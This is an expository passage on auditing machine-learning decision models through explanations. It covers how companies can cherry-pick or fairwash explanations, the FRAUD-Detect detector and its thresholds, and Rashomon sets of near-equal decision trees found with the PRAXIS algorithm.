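If the program follows one of the four exactly, two queries are enough to tell which. A real program has exceptions, so the auditor should repeat the test with many applicants. The equivalent test for a concept inside a neural network is to change the activations, as de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did with the trains.

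An edit that leaves the program's answer unchanged is weaker evidence than one that changes it. If the program infers birthplace from the surname, editing only the birthplace won't affect its answer. Some edited applications may also be unlike anything the program normally receives, and a dishonest company can exploit this by making a model behave well only on such inputs. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes an attack that keeps a model biased on real data but makes it appear unbiased when tested with LIME and SHAP, because many of the altered inputs they use look unrealistic. Real applicants from the two rare rows are therefore better evidence than invented ones, when an auditor can find them.

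### Who chooses the theory

A company that may pick one of 600 rule lists has far more opportunity to mislead than one that must submit the result of a procedure fixed in advance. An auditor could also collect the model's decisions and fit the theory independently. That prevents the company from choosing the list, but an auditor who used the scoring above would still report the rule about renting.

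Another option is to let readers ask their own questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the six remaining law students a tool that could show, for instance, how the bail model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six (17%) trusted the model, close to the 9.1% among students who had seen the model itself. Six people are too few to establish much, and the approach requires readers to know what to ask about.

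If the company does choose, an auditor can check whether its theory misdescribes one group more than the other. Shamsabadi and colleagues built a detector for this, FRAUD-Detect, which needs only the model's past decisions and the ability to query the theory. For each group, it calculates how often the theory accepts people the model accepted, and how often it accepts people the model rejected. It raises an alarm if the difference in these rates between the groups exceeds a chosen threshold. In the earlier example with one woman in ten, the theory accepts 12.5% of the women the model rejected and possibly none of the men the model rejected, even though its overall fidelity is 99%.

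How much a company can understate the gap between groups depends heavily on the detector's threshold. For one model of the Florida data, the true gap was 0.214. With the threshold at 0.2, a company that knew about the detector could present an explanation showing no gap without being flagged. At 0.1, the smallest gap it could present was 0.107, half the true one. A stricter threshold would leave less room for understatement but could result in honest companies being flagged, since their theories also fit some groups better than others.

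### Reporting every near-equal theory

Instead of defending one theory, an analyst can report all those that score nearly as well as the best. Researchers call this collection a Rashomon set, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For decision trees, Heile and colleagues define it as every tree t, up to a chosen depth, with

- score(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × (lowest score of any tree),

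where ε is the tolerance. The lender's best tree scores 46. With a tolerance of 10%, the limit is 50.6 and the tree about birthplace, at 54, is left out. With a tolerance of 20%, the limit is 55.2 and the reader sees both. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the right tolerance depends on the application, so an analyst should state it and try more than one.

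Finding the whole set is hard because 20 yes-or-no features alone allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four. PRAXIS, the algorithm by Heile and colleagues, avoids examining most of them. For each possible first question, it uses a fast method to build a good tree below that question. If this tree exceeds the limit, PRAXIS discards the question. Otherwise, it repeats the search on each of the two branches. It can miss a valid tree when the fast method does badly, but in their tests it regularly recovered almost the full set, with orders of magnitude less time and memory than earlier algorithms. A modified version is guaranteed to include every near-equal tree that has the form of a simple rule list. Heile and colleagues fit trees to data, but the same search works on a model's answers.

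*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) reports that existing methods for large rule-based theories scale poorly as the tolerance, the number of candidate rules or the permitted length grows. Preparing the data can also remove competing models before the search starts. *ArborEnum* (2026) lists trees that perform almost equally well over numerical features, and finds that converting these features into too few yes-or-no questions can hide good trees and important variables.

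Thousands of trees are too many to read, so the analyst has to summarise them, for example by reporting the range of a property such as unfairness. In 2021 Aïvodji and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest unfairness among explanations with a given fidelity, and found a wider range on *adult* than on the Florida records. If explanations with 95% fidelity range from no unfairness to as much as the model has, a company's fair-looking explanation is not evidence that the model is fair. The analyst can also report which conditions appear in every tree and which inputs the trees classify differently, then query the model on those inputs and discard the trees that disagree with it.

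In the traffic-signal experiment, the set would have contained both the top-row and the bottom-row definitions, which would have shown that the choice between them was open. But the set is limited to the features in the table. If the lender's table had no columns for birthplace, none of the trees would include it. The trees might all contain a rule that the program refuses renters, and a reader could mistake that agreement for evidence that it does.
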